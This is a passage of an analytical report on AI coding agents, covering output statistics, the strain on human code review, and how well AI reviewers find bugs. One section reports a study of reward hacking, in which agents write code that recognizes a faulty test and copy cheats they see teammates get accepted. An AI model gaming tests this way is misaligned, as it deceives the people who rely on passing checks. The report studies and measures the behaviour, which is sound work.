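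After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are smaller than those in the GitHub study, partly because the figures cover employees who never used the agents. To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Firms resolve an issue once the code is in production, so resolved issues measure shipping more closely than commits do. They found no statistically significant increase in resolved issues, and no sign that the issues had become bigger.

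Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica's article at length, slightly overstates the result in its headline. The data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but not a smaller one. In the GitHub study, sync agents increased releases by a little less than a third as much as they increased pull requests. At the same ratio, the 23% increase in pull requests here would mean about 7% more finished work, which Chen and Stratton could easily have missed.

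The study does have good evidence that review slowed down. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, the number of comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share in which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled. By Little's law, the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. With 23% more pull requests and a 49% longer wait, the average number open would rise by a factor of 1.23 × 1.49, or about 1.83. A team that used to have 20 open would have about 37.

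But a longer wait doesn't by itself reduce output. If every pull request takes three days longer and all of them still get merged, the firm ships everything three days late and then continues at the new, faster rate. Slow review can explain the missing output only if developers abandon more changes, if each finished task needs more pull requests, or if reviewing takes time away from other work. The near-doubling in requested changes fits the second explanation best. In that case the problem may be the quality of the submissions as much as a shortage of reviewers. (When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of the study, it said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Both could be true if reviewers catch the extra faults before release.)

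Limited demand is another possible explanation. If a firm's customers want only so many new features, faster coding produces code that nobody is in a hurry to finish. A firm in that position might be expected to cut engineering jobs. Chen and Stratton found no significant cut, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because their data could not rule out a decline of up to 13.8% in engineering employment.

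The evidence on demand is stronger for public apps. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings went from 79% to 86%. Many people can now get an app through the store's checks but then struggle to attract users. Either the extra apps are worse, or users have no more time than before to find and try them, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

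Some of the difference may come from the way the researchers count. A team that releases once a month makes 12 releases a year, however much it puts into each one. Agents also tend to write longer code for the same job, which raises the number of lines without adding anything to release. Both effects make the difference between 741% and 20% look larger than the real loss between writing code and releasing it. They don't explain the longer reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms, so slow checking is probably part of the reason there, but there is little evidence that it is the main one.

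Both studies also cover older tools. The GitHub study follows adopters only to the end of 2025, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Today's agents probably produce more code per developer and may also be better at the later stages.

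## Having people review AI-written changes

In Chen and Stratton's study, pull requests took 49% longer to merge after firms adopted coding agents. Reviewers may have spent the extra time reading more carefully, or the pull requests may have sat unopened. Knowing what a good review involves, and which parts of it AI makes harder, helps in judging how much the delay matters.

### From purpose to approval

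The reviewer of the online shop's delivery rule first has to find out what the change is meant to do. The description reads "free delivery on orders of $50 or more", which doesn't make clear whether the $50 is before or after coupons. The reviewer can look up the owner's original request or ask the developer. Without this step the rest of the review is worth little, because whether the rule is right depends on what the owner wanted.

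Next, the reviewer checks the code against that purpose. An order of exactly $50 should qualify, so the condition has to be "at least 50", not "more than 50". This takes a minute or two for six lines.

Missing cases are harder to find because nothing on the screen points to them. The reviewer has to think of the coupon, and of the customer who orders $60 of goods and returns $20 of them. The agent's three passing tests don't help. Spotting these cases depends more on knowing the shop than on knowing how to program.

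The reviewer also checks how the change fits the existing code. If the shop already has a function that works out the total after coupons, the new rule should use it. Then the reviewer approves the change or returns it. Here, a good reviewer would ask for the after-coupon total and a fourth test, which checks that delivery still costs $6 on a $55 basket with a $10 coupon. Somebody then has to read the corrected version, since a correction can introduce new faults.

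AI seems to be shifting reviewers' effort toward purpose and design. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. Of those who could compare their reviews with the time before AI, 71% said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. (Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and only 9% of the people they contacted gave usable answers.)

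### When the author can't explain the change

Asking the person who wrote a line is the quickest way to learn why it is there. In the same survey, 24% of respondents said that in at least half of their reviews the author could not explain or justify a change. This had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%. One engineer described asking authors about a choice and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that".

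Without an author's explanation, a reviewer can't tell whether an unexpected change was deliberate. A colleague who adds an exception for orders from Norway to a shop's code probably has a reason, but an agent may add one that nobody asked for. One interviewee regularly asked authors whether they had meant to include such extras, and said they often hadn't. A reviewer can use an AI model to find out what the code does, but not what the shop's owner wanted, unless somebody wrote that down.

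Reviewers also can no longer read a careful senior colleague's work more lightly than a newcomer's, which used to leave them more time for the changes that needed it. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because reviewers don't know how closely the author checked the code.

Some faults are hard to see even with a close reading. Another interviewee recalled an AI-written fix for an email program that solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after the merge. In the survey, 40% said they came across subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, and 26% said less often.

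In the same survey, 47% of respondents said that descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. Respondents also reported that authors ignored comments less often, and there was no clear change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing. The interviewees were more negative, but Newman and colleagues had mostly chosen them for their heavy review loads. AI apparently makes it easy to supply a good description, but the author may not have written it and may not be able to defend it.

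### A fault that tests miss

A change can work and still fit the codebase poorly. Suppose the agent writes its own calculation of the after-coupon total instead of using the shop's existing function. All the tests pass, including the one with the coupon. Six months later, the shop changes its coupon rules and a developer updates the existing function, but the delivery rule still uses the old coupon rules.

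In *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, Constantin (2026) reported that DesignVerse, a startup in Bucharest, tested two widely used coding agents on 15 private codebases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defense. Each codebase was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines. The agents used the organization's own components only 55–59% of the time. Otherwise, they invented a component or chose a public one when an internal one existed.

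DesignVerse sells a system that supplies agents with a company's code and documents, and its product scored 92%. The two agents had access to all the code but no custom instructions, and DesignVerse's product ran on a different model, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the extra context helped. Old systems written in languages such as COBOL and Ada are also a hard test. Some of these faults would show up without a reviewer, since code that calls an invented component usually fails when someone tries to build or run it, but public substitutes are more likely to go unnoticed.

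Newman and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, provide some support. In their survey, 39% said they saw code that duplicated existing functions more often than before AI and 26% said less often, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. One interviewee worked in a repository with more than 22,000 projects, where an agent may never find the one that already solved the problem, but a reviewer who has worked there for years might remember it.

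### Why a little more code can mean a much longer wait

Suppose one reviewer handles all of a team's pull requests, which arrive at random times. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Let ρ be the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews, and let the unit of time be the average length of a review.

If W is the average wait before a review starts, a pull request spends W + 1 units in the system. By Little's law, the average number in the system, including the one under review, is then ρ(W + 1). A new arrival has to wait for all of these, which takes one unit each on average, so

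W = ρ(W + 1), and therefore W = ρ/(1 − ρ).

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait, in reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

A 25% rise in pull requests, which half of LeadDev's respondents had reached or passed, would take a reviewer from 75% load to about 94% and the average wait from 3 reviews to 15. If each review also took 10% longer because the changes were bigger, the load would reach 103% and the backlog would grow without limit. For example, a reviewer who can handle 20 pull requests a week but receives 22 would be 104 behind after a year.

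The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed code for 6–10 hours a week. For someone who does eight one-hour reviews a week, a wait of 19 reviews lasts more than two weeks.

The numbers depend on the assumptions. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long. If two reviewers shared one queue and were both busy 95% of the time, the wait would be about 9 reviews instead of 19. In each case, the wait still rises steeply as the load approaches 100%.

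The amount of code to review can rise quickly. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change at Meta had roughly doubled in length within a year, while the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, so each developer was producing about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

A short review queue doesn't prove that a team is keeping up, because managers may have dropped the review requirement or authors may have abandoned their changes.

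### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what happens under this pressure. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and put no limit on spending on AI tools. The researchers, who were independent of the company, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

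The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues who did not in the same month, and attributed roughly a 1.5-fold rise to AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was also due to AI.

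The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed a great deal as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
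| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 39 received a reviewer's comment and 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310, of which about 65 receive a comment and 99 have no human review. So reviewers comment on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review has grown roughly ninefold.

This is much better evidence of a verification gap than the surveys, at least for human checking. It comes from the company's own records, covers more than two years and shows code getting past reviewers rather than just waiting for them. Even so, an approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. And most of the changes that no person reviewed probably had an automated review.

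Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again mainly because more changes skipped careful review.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This counts against the simplest reading of the verification gap, which is that less checking lets more bad code through. On that reading, the share should have risen.

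### Are reverts a good measure of quality?

Reverts are useful evidence because the code-hosting service records them automatically, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, and because teams usually revert a change when something is clearly wrong with it. If the missing reviews had been preventing many obvious failures, and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have become more common.

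But a team reverts a change only if it notices the fault, and faults like the one in the shop's delivery rule can go unnoticed for a long time. Even when somebody spots the loss, the developer will probably correct one line instead of removing the whole rule, especially if an agent can write the correction in minutes. That correction would count as a bug fix, not a revert.

At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work. Taking each developer's use of AI into account, the researchers estimated a 2.6-fold increase in fixes, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing old faults or new ones. The figures also depend partly on pull request titles, which AI tools write more consistently.

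The researchers tried to separate these explanations by looking at what authors did in the week after merging an AI-written change. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than just with repairs. The test is rough because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the code in the AI-written change.

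The total number of reverts, which is what users of the product experience, can rise even when the share of changes that are reverts is stable. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold on the same estimates, so there were more reverts in total even though each change was less likely to be one.

*Agentic Code Review*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, cites much worse figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing engineering work. The ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7%, more than tripling. Incidents are closer than reverts to what users care about, and He and colleagues had no data on them. But Faros profits from concern about this problem, as the essay acknowledges, and the ratio could depend heavily on how Faros defines an incident. The essay also reports a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. If this refers to their number rather than their share,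 it might only reflect growth in the total number of pull requests.

He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower or hidden costs. That seems right. Automated review may have caught many of the problems people no longer checked for, or the company may have dropped human review mainly where it had rarely found anything. Either would explain why a ninefold rise in changes without human review did so little visible damage.

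### Is review getting thinner elsewhere?

He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favorable place for AI, so other firms' results may differ. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covered 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written changes fell in the same repositories over the same period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. The researchers attribute the shift to habit and a growing workload. Reviewers might also have learned which of an agent's changes they could safely trust, which would produce much the same figures.

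Public AI projects show less change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request across 224 organizations. The share stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with them, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

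A small number of very active contributors therefore seem to account for the gap. Among those whom the study calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so these people were already working with less review than others. (Public labels miss most use of agents, so the 80% probably includes a good deal of AI-generated code too.)

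Kerner reported that 82% of respondents to the LeadDev survey sponsored by CodeRabbit said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. An engineer at He and colleagues' company could truthfully have said the same, even though only 68% of its pull requests had a human review. In an earlier LeadDev survey with a stricter question, 57% of 500 engineering leaders said their teams had a person review every line, according to Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026). Harness, which sells release tools, was LeadDev's partner for that survey.

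Other answers in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey suggest that many reviews are fairly shallow. When asked how well they understood AI-generated code, 58% of respondents said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. Few organizations could tell whether any of this was doing harm, because only 22% tracked the defects that reached production.

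JetBrains' October report on CI/CD, the automated pipelines that build, test and release code, describes similar problems in less detail. Pogorelec wrote that teams using AI complained that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess, but gave no percentages. The difficulty of assessing reliability is arguably more serious, because extra reviewers can shorten a queue but may be no better at judging the code. JetBrains recruited respondents on the blog of TeamCity, its own CI/CD product. In the invitation, *The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open* (2026), JetBrains wrote that AI-assisted development "is increasing the volume of code being written", which may have encouraged complaints about volume.

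### Making better use of reviewers' time

Newman and colleagues asked which practices had helped with review. Respondents could choose up to two that they had used or seen in use, so a rare practice could not get many votes. The last column below therefore shows each practice's votes divided by the number of people familiar with it.

| Practice | Familiar with it | In their top two | Top two, among those familiar |
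|---|---|---|---|
| Telling reviewers more about the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Expecting authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Blocking changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assigning more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

The correction is rough, because anyone who knew only two practices could pick both, and it measures opinions rather than results. But with it, size limits look much more promising than they do from their 11% alone, and extra reviewers look less promising, perhaps because new reviewers don't know the code.

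Smaller changes address the most common complaint in that survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that changes were too large in at least half of their reviews. Splitting changes also shortens the wait for review. In the queue model, if a reviewer is busy 75% of the time with one-hour reviews, the average wait is three hours. Splitting every change into two half-hour reviews cuts the wait to an hour and a half, with the same total work.

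That calculation leaves out the time a reviewer spends understanding the background to a change. Suppose this takes 10 minutes of each one-hour review. Splitting each change in half then produces two 35-minute reviews, the reviewer is busy 87.5% of the time, and the wait rises to about four hours. Splitting works best where each part makes sense by itself. One agent's feature split into ten fragments could easily take longer to review than the whole.

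A change's size is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The delivery rule is only six lines long, but it affects what every customer pays. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights, databases and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. Many organizations would first have to work out which changes are risky, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need a closer look.

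Meta, which scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, has the best evidence for sorting changes by risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so an hour spent reviewing flagged changes would catch many more problems.

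Meta's system, RADAR, combines this score with fixed rules and an AI review, and lets some low-risk changes through without human review. It had processed more than 535,000 changes by the time of the study. These changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and Meta later reverted them one-third as often. Since RADAR selects for safe changes, these ratios mostly show that the selection works. To test whether skipping human review was harmless, Meta would need to send some equally safe changes to reviewers and compare the results.

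A limit on open pull requests directly shortens the queue. By Little's law, a team that merges five a day and has 40 open takes an average of eight days to merge each one. With a limit of 10 open and the same merge rate, it takes two. But the remaining work may just pile up on developers' computers. The limit helps if developers respond by reviewing other people's code instead of generating more. Meta uses a related control, a daily cap on how many automated changes of each type can go through, but Adams and colleagues don't measure its effect separately, so the case for limits rests mainly on arithmetic.

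When a change has a named owner, the reviewer knows whom to ask, and the owner has a reason to read the code before submitting it. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. If a team hasn't settled this beforehand, the requester and the approver can each reasonably assume that the other checked the code.

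There is little direct evidence that naming an owner reduces faults. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers rated reviewing only a smaller part of the codebase among the most helpful ways to manage their attention, which suggests that familiarity with the code helps. But ownership can lengthen the wait for review. If two owners each review only their own area and are busy 95% of the time, a change waits on average for the time it takes to do 19 reviews, compared with about 9 if the owners share a queue. Having a second person who knows each area well enough to step in would remove much of that extra wait.

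## Having AI review AI-written changes

At the company that doubled its output, AI reviews became more common as human reviews became rarer. Nearly half of the organizations in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. How much this narrows the verification gap depends on how many faults an AI reviewer finds and whether the AI that wrote the code would have missed them.

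### What the reviewer reads and writes

An AI reviewer usually gets the changed lines, the title and description of the pull request, and a copy of the repository. It can open other files and often run commands. Neither the code nor the description shows which total the owner meant in the online shop's delivery rule, so the most useful comment the reviewer could make is to ask the owner which one.

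The reviewer returns a list of findings. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, each finding gives a file, a range of lines, a type (such as bug or security), a severity, an explanation and sometimes replacement code. Some tools only post the findings as comments, and the developer decides what to do. Others also return a pass or fail verdict, and a team can block the merge until the change passes.

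*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ten models did during reviews. The models used 75% of their steps to read and search, and only 8% to run code.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose a set of changes contains 10 faults and the reviewer posts 20 warnings. If six of the warnings each identify a different fault and the rest are wrong, recall is 60% and precision is 30%. The reviewer misses four faults, which move on toward production, and developers spend time on 14 false alarms.

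Low recall does the most harm when a team doesn't know about it, because people read less carefully once they think something else has checked the code. Low precision wastes time at first and later also lets faults through, since a developer who has dismissed 14 false alarms may well dismiss the next warning too.

It is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a review tool of that name with Claude Code on 1,505 known issues, with both tools running the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code wrote 5,980 comments and found 435 of the issues, while OpenCodeReview wrote 889 comments and found 301. The 134 extra issues therefore came with 5,091 extra comments, or 38 each. If it takes a minute to read and dismiss a comment, that is a good price for a fault in the payment system and a bad one for a clumsy variable name. (Comments about real problems missing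 from the list count as wrong, so both tools' precision is probably better than these figures suggest.)

Developers reject many AI review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's reviewer that drew a response from developers, who accepted 36% and rejected 56%. Some of the rejected comments may have been right but not worth acting on. Tools from a year earlier did worse by a related measure, the share of valid comments that led to a code change. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), that share was 1–19% for AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% for comments by people.

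An AI reviewer can also write useful comments and still miss most defects, so a team that judges it by its comments can greatly overrate it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. They rated 78% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8% of the defects.

### How many faults do the newest models find?

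To measure recall, researchers need changes with known faults. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used human reviewers' comments on 350 pull requests, and eight models found 15–31% of the issues the reviewers had raised. But some of those comments are matters of taste, and a model gets no credit for finding a bug that the reviewers missed.

Yang, He and colleagues instead used bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. Half of their 1,000 open-source bugs were found during human review and half only after the merge. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave the AI reviewer the repository as it was then, without mentioning a bug. A bug counted as found if one of the reviewer's first five comments described it. Three AI models judged this by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 40.

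In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for 265 security flaws in programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In most cases they confirmed the flaw by running an attack that worked after the change that introduced the flaw, but not before that change or after the repair.

| Study | Changes | Source of the known faults | Highest recall |
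|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | 350 | Comments by human reviewers | 31% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 | Reported bugs, traced back from their fixes | About 33% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 1,000 | Bugs that developers confirmed and fixed | 72% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | 265 | Disclosed security flaws | 78% (Grok 4.6) |

The bottom two results are higher partly because they come from newer models. On the same 1,000 bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) found 48% and Opus 5 (July 2026) found 72%.

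The 72% is an average across two groups of bugs. The model's first five comments identified 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those that surfaced only after the merge. The 64% is the best evidence for AI review, because those bugs had escaped whatever checks took place before the merge. Reviewing a change cost about $3.40 and took about 11 minutes. The model can work at any hour and review every pull request, including those that would otherwise get no review.

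Yang, He and colleagues also estimate that people and the model together would catch 82% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The estimate depends on the sample, in which people caught half of the bugs and the model found 64% of the rest. At that rate, a team whose reviewers already catch 80% would reach about 93%, a gain of 13 points instead of 32.

In that study, people were better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, such as the shop's second calculation of the after-coupon total, and worse at spotting severe bugs. An AI reviewer's chance of finding the bug fell as changes grew, much as people's does, even though it had every changed line in its input.

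AI review will probably be less useful in everyday work than in this study. Every change in the sample contained a bug, so the 72% doesn't cover clean code. Opus 5 also made about six findings per change, and the researchers didn't count how many were right. *PROBE* (2026) gives a rough idea of that share, but on a harder task, searching whole repositories for bugs. Opus 5 reported 1,707 problems in five projects, and 10% matched bugs that the maintainers had fixed, though some of the others may be real.

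The models also did worse, by up to 25.5%, on another 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Only 23% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

Finally, inaccurate descriptions can mislead AI reviewers. In one case from the Selenium project, the pull request description and a note in the code both described behavior that the code didn't have, and every model approved the faulty line. This could become a bigger problem as AI writes more of the descriptions, too.

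In most of the reviews that missed the bug, the model had opened the file containing it. Across all models, the reviewing model opened that file in 96% of reviews, commented on it in 80% and identified the bug in 56%. Similarly, in 68% of the misses in the security study, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem.

### When the reviewer can block a merge

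An AI reviewer that controls the merge must decide whether its concerns are serious enough to block the change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* with 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a close comparison with the official fix. The reviewer could write and run its own tests, and had to pass or fail each change.

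At its default effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47% of the wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 9 cents per review. It passed 67% of the wrong changes with less effort and 45% with more. Some of the passes may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

A gate's precision also depends on how much bad code arrives. If w is the share of changes that are wrong, r the share of wrong changes that the gate blocks, and f the share of correct changes that it blocks, then

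precision = wr / (wr + (1 − w)f).

For Opus 5.5, r is about 0.53 and f about 0.06. If one change in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, 65% of the blocked changes deserve it. If one in twenty is wrong, only about a third do. So the better a team's code already is, the more often the gate will annoy people for nothing. (The value of f comes from only two changes, so these percentages are rough.)

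Cuadron and Gupta (2026), both at Amazon, report much worse results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten models judge 2,180 pieces of agent-written code, half of which were wrong. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven models, including Opus 5.5, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The results may differ from the Django ones because of harder faults or because of what the reviewers had to work with. In either case, a pass from an AI reviewer is weak evidence that a change is correct. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting these tools decide what to merge, and Yang, He and colleagues would allow it only for narrow changes that can do little damage.

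### Faults that every model misses

An imperfect reviewer can still be useful as a second check if it catches faults that the first check missed. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults and each check misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, the second check misses 20% of the 20 faults that the first missed, so 4 get past both. If the second check misses 80% of those 20 faults, 16 get past both.

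The second checker has a recall of 80% in both cases. In the second case, it misses 16 of the 20 faults that the first checker missed, but only 4 of the other 80. A team that tests each checker separately would see no difference between the cases, even though the second check removes 16 faults in the first case and only 4 in the second.

The results of the security study are closer to the second case. Its four leading models, from xAI, OpenAI, Z.ai and Anthropic, missed 22%, 24%, 25% and 26% of the flaws. If their mistakes were independent, the share that all four missed would be

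0.22 × 0.24 × 0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.34%,

or about one of the 265 flaws. In fact, all four missed 24. Adding the other four models brought this down only to 23. Some flaws may just be hard for any reviewer, but for a team the effect is the same as if the models shared a bias.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern outside code review. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better reviewers won't necessarily differ more in what they miss.

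### Does it matter which model reviews?

There is little evidence that models favor code because it is their own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek 75% of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also chose Haiku's 63–64% of the time. Haiku mostly seemed to favor code that came with written documentation. After the researchers removed such differences in style, no model significantly preferred its own code.

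A model can miss mistakes in its own code even when it judges that code without bias. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this on programming problems, with reviewers that could revise the code but not run it. GPT-5.5's first drafts passed 71.6% of the time. The pass rate rose to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, and to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them instead. Self-review therefore produced about 70% of the gain that Claude's review did. When Claude wrote the drafts, no reviewer improved them.

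In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 57%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Yang, He and colleagues found no advantage in using different models. Combining three reviews by the same model caught 61% of the bugs, and combining reviews by three different models caught 60%.

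Reviewing code in a fresh session, where the reviewer can't see the conversation that produced it, is meant to give an independent opinion. After excluding one set of results of uncertain origin, Song found that a fresh session made only a small difference, which could easily be due to chance. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported a benefit.

Evidence from running the code seems to help more. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six AI reviewers wrongly rejected fewer changes when they had the official test results. Two of them then judged every change correctly. In another study, merely telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference. The tests also have to be good, and tests that a model writes for itself can fail correct code.

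Cuadron and Gupta found that even one bit of outside information helps coding agents. They gave agents series of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the last. The agents completed 51% of the series on their own, and 59% when they were told if a request had failed verification and given one chance to repair the code. Restarting without that message didn't help.

In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security firm SRLabs suggests that nobody work on an AI finding until it comes with a failing test, a way to reproduce the problem or an argument for how an attacker could reach it. For the shop, this evidence could be a $55 basket with a $10 coupon and a delivery charge of zero. A developer can check this in a minute, and the owner can say whether the charge is wrong without reading any code.

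### Cheating that spreads between agents

The faults discussed so far have been honest mistakes, but agents can also cheat, for example by writing code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such cheating spreads, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

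Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Once they saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

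One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 cheated as well. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test.

When a team's agents approve each other's code, blocking a bad change may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Hiding rejected attempts might help, but Vaid didn't test that. Mistaken approvals look more dangerous, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only cut copying from 96% to 68%.

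The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents whose work it judged, so the experiments give no evidence that agents cover for each other. But code that names a test's inputs is much easier to recognize than a delivery rule that uses the wrong total, so this success is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch ordinary faults. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one OpenAI model for about 80% of the agents, and gave every agent a test that it couldn't honestly pass, so the results don't measure how often cheating starts in real repositories.

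The habit also faded when the conversation ended. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh session for each task may therefore do more to contain cheating than to find bugs.

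## Testing the code and scanning it for security flaws

AI reviewers judge changes better when they can see the results of good tests, but coding agents now write many of the tests too. Automated checks take minutes and work the same way on a team's fiftieth change of the week as on its first, so they are the easiest way to keep up with a growing volume of code. The problems each check catches depend on what it compares the code with.

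### From compiling to checking packages

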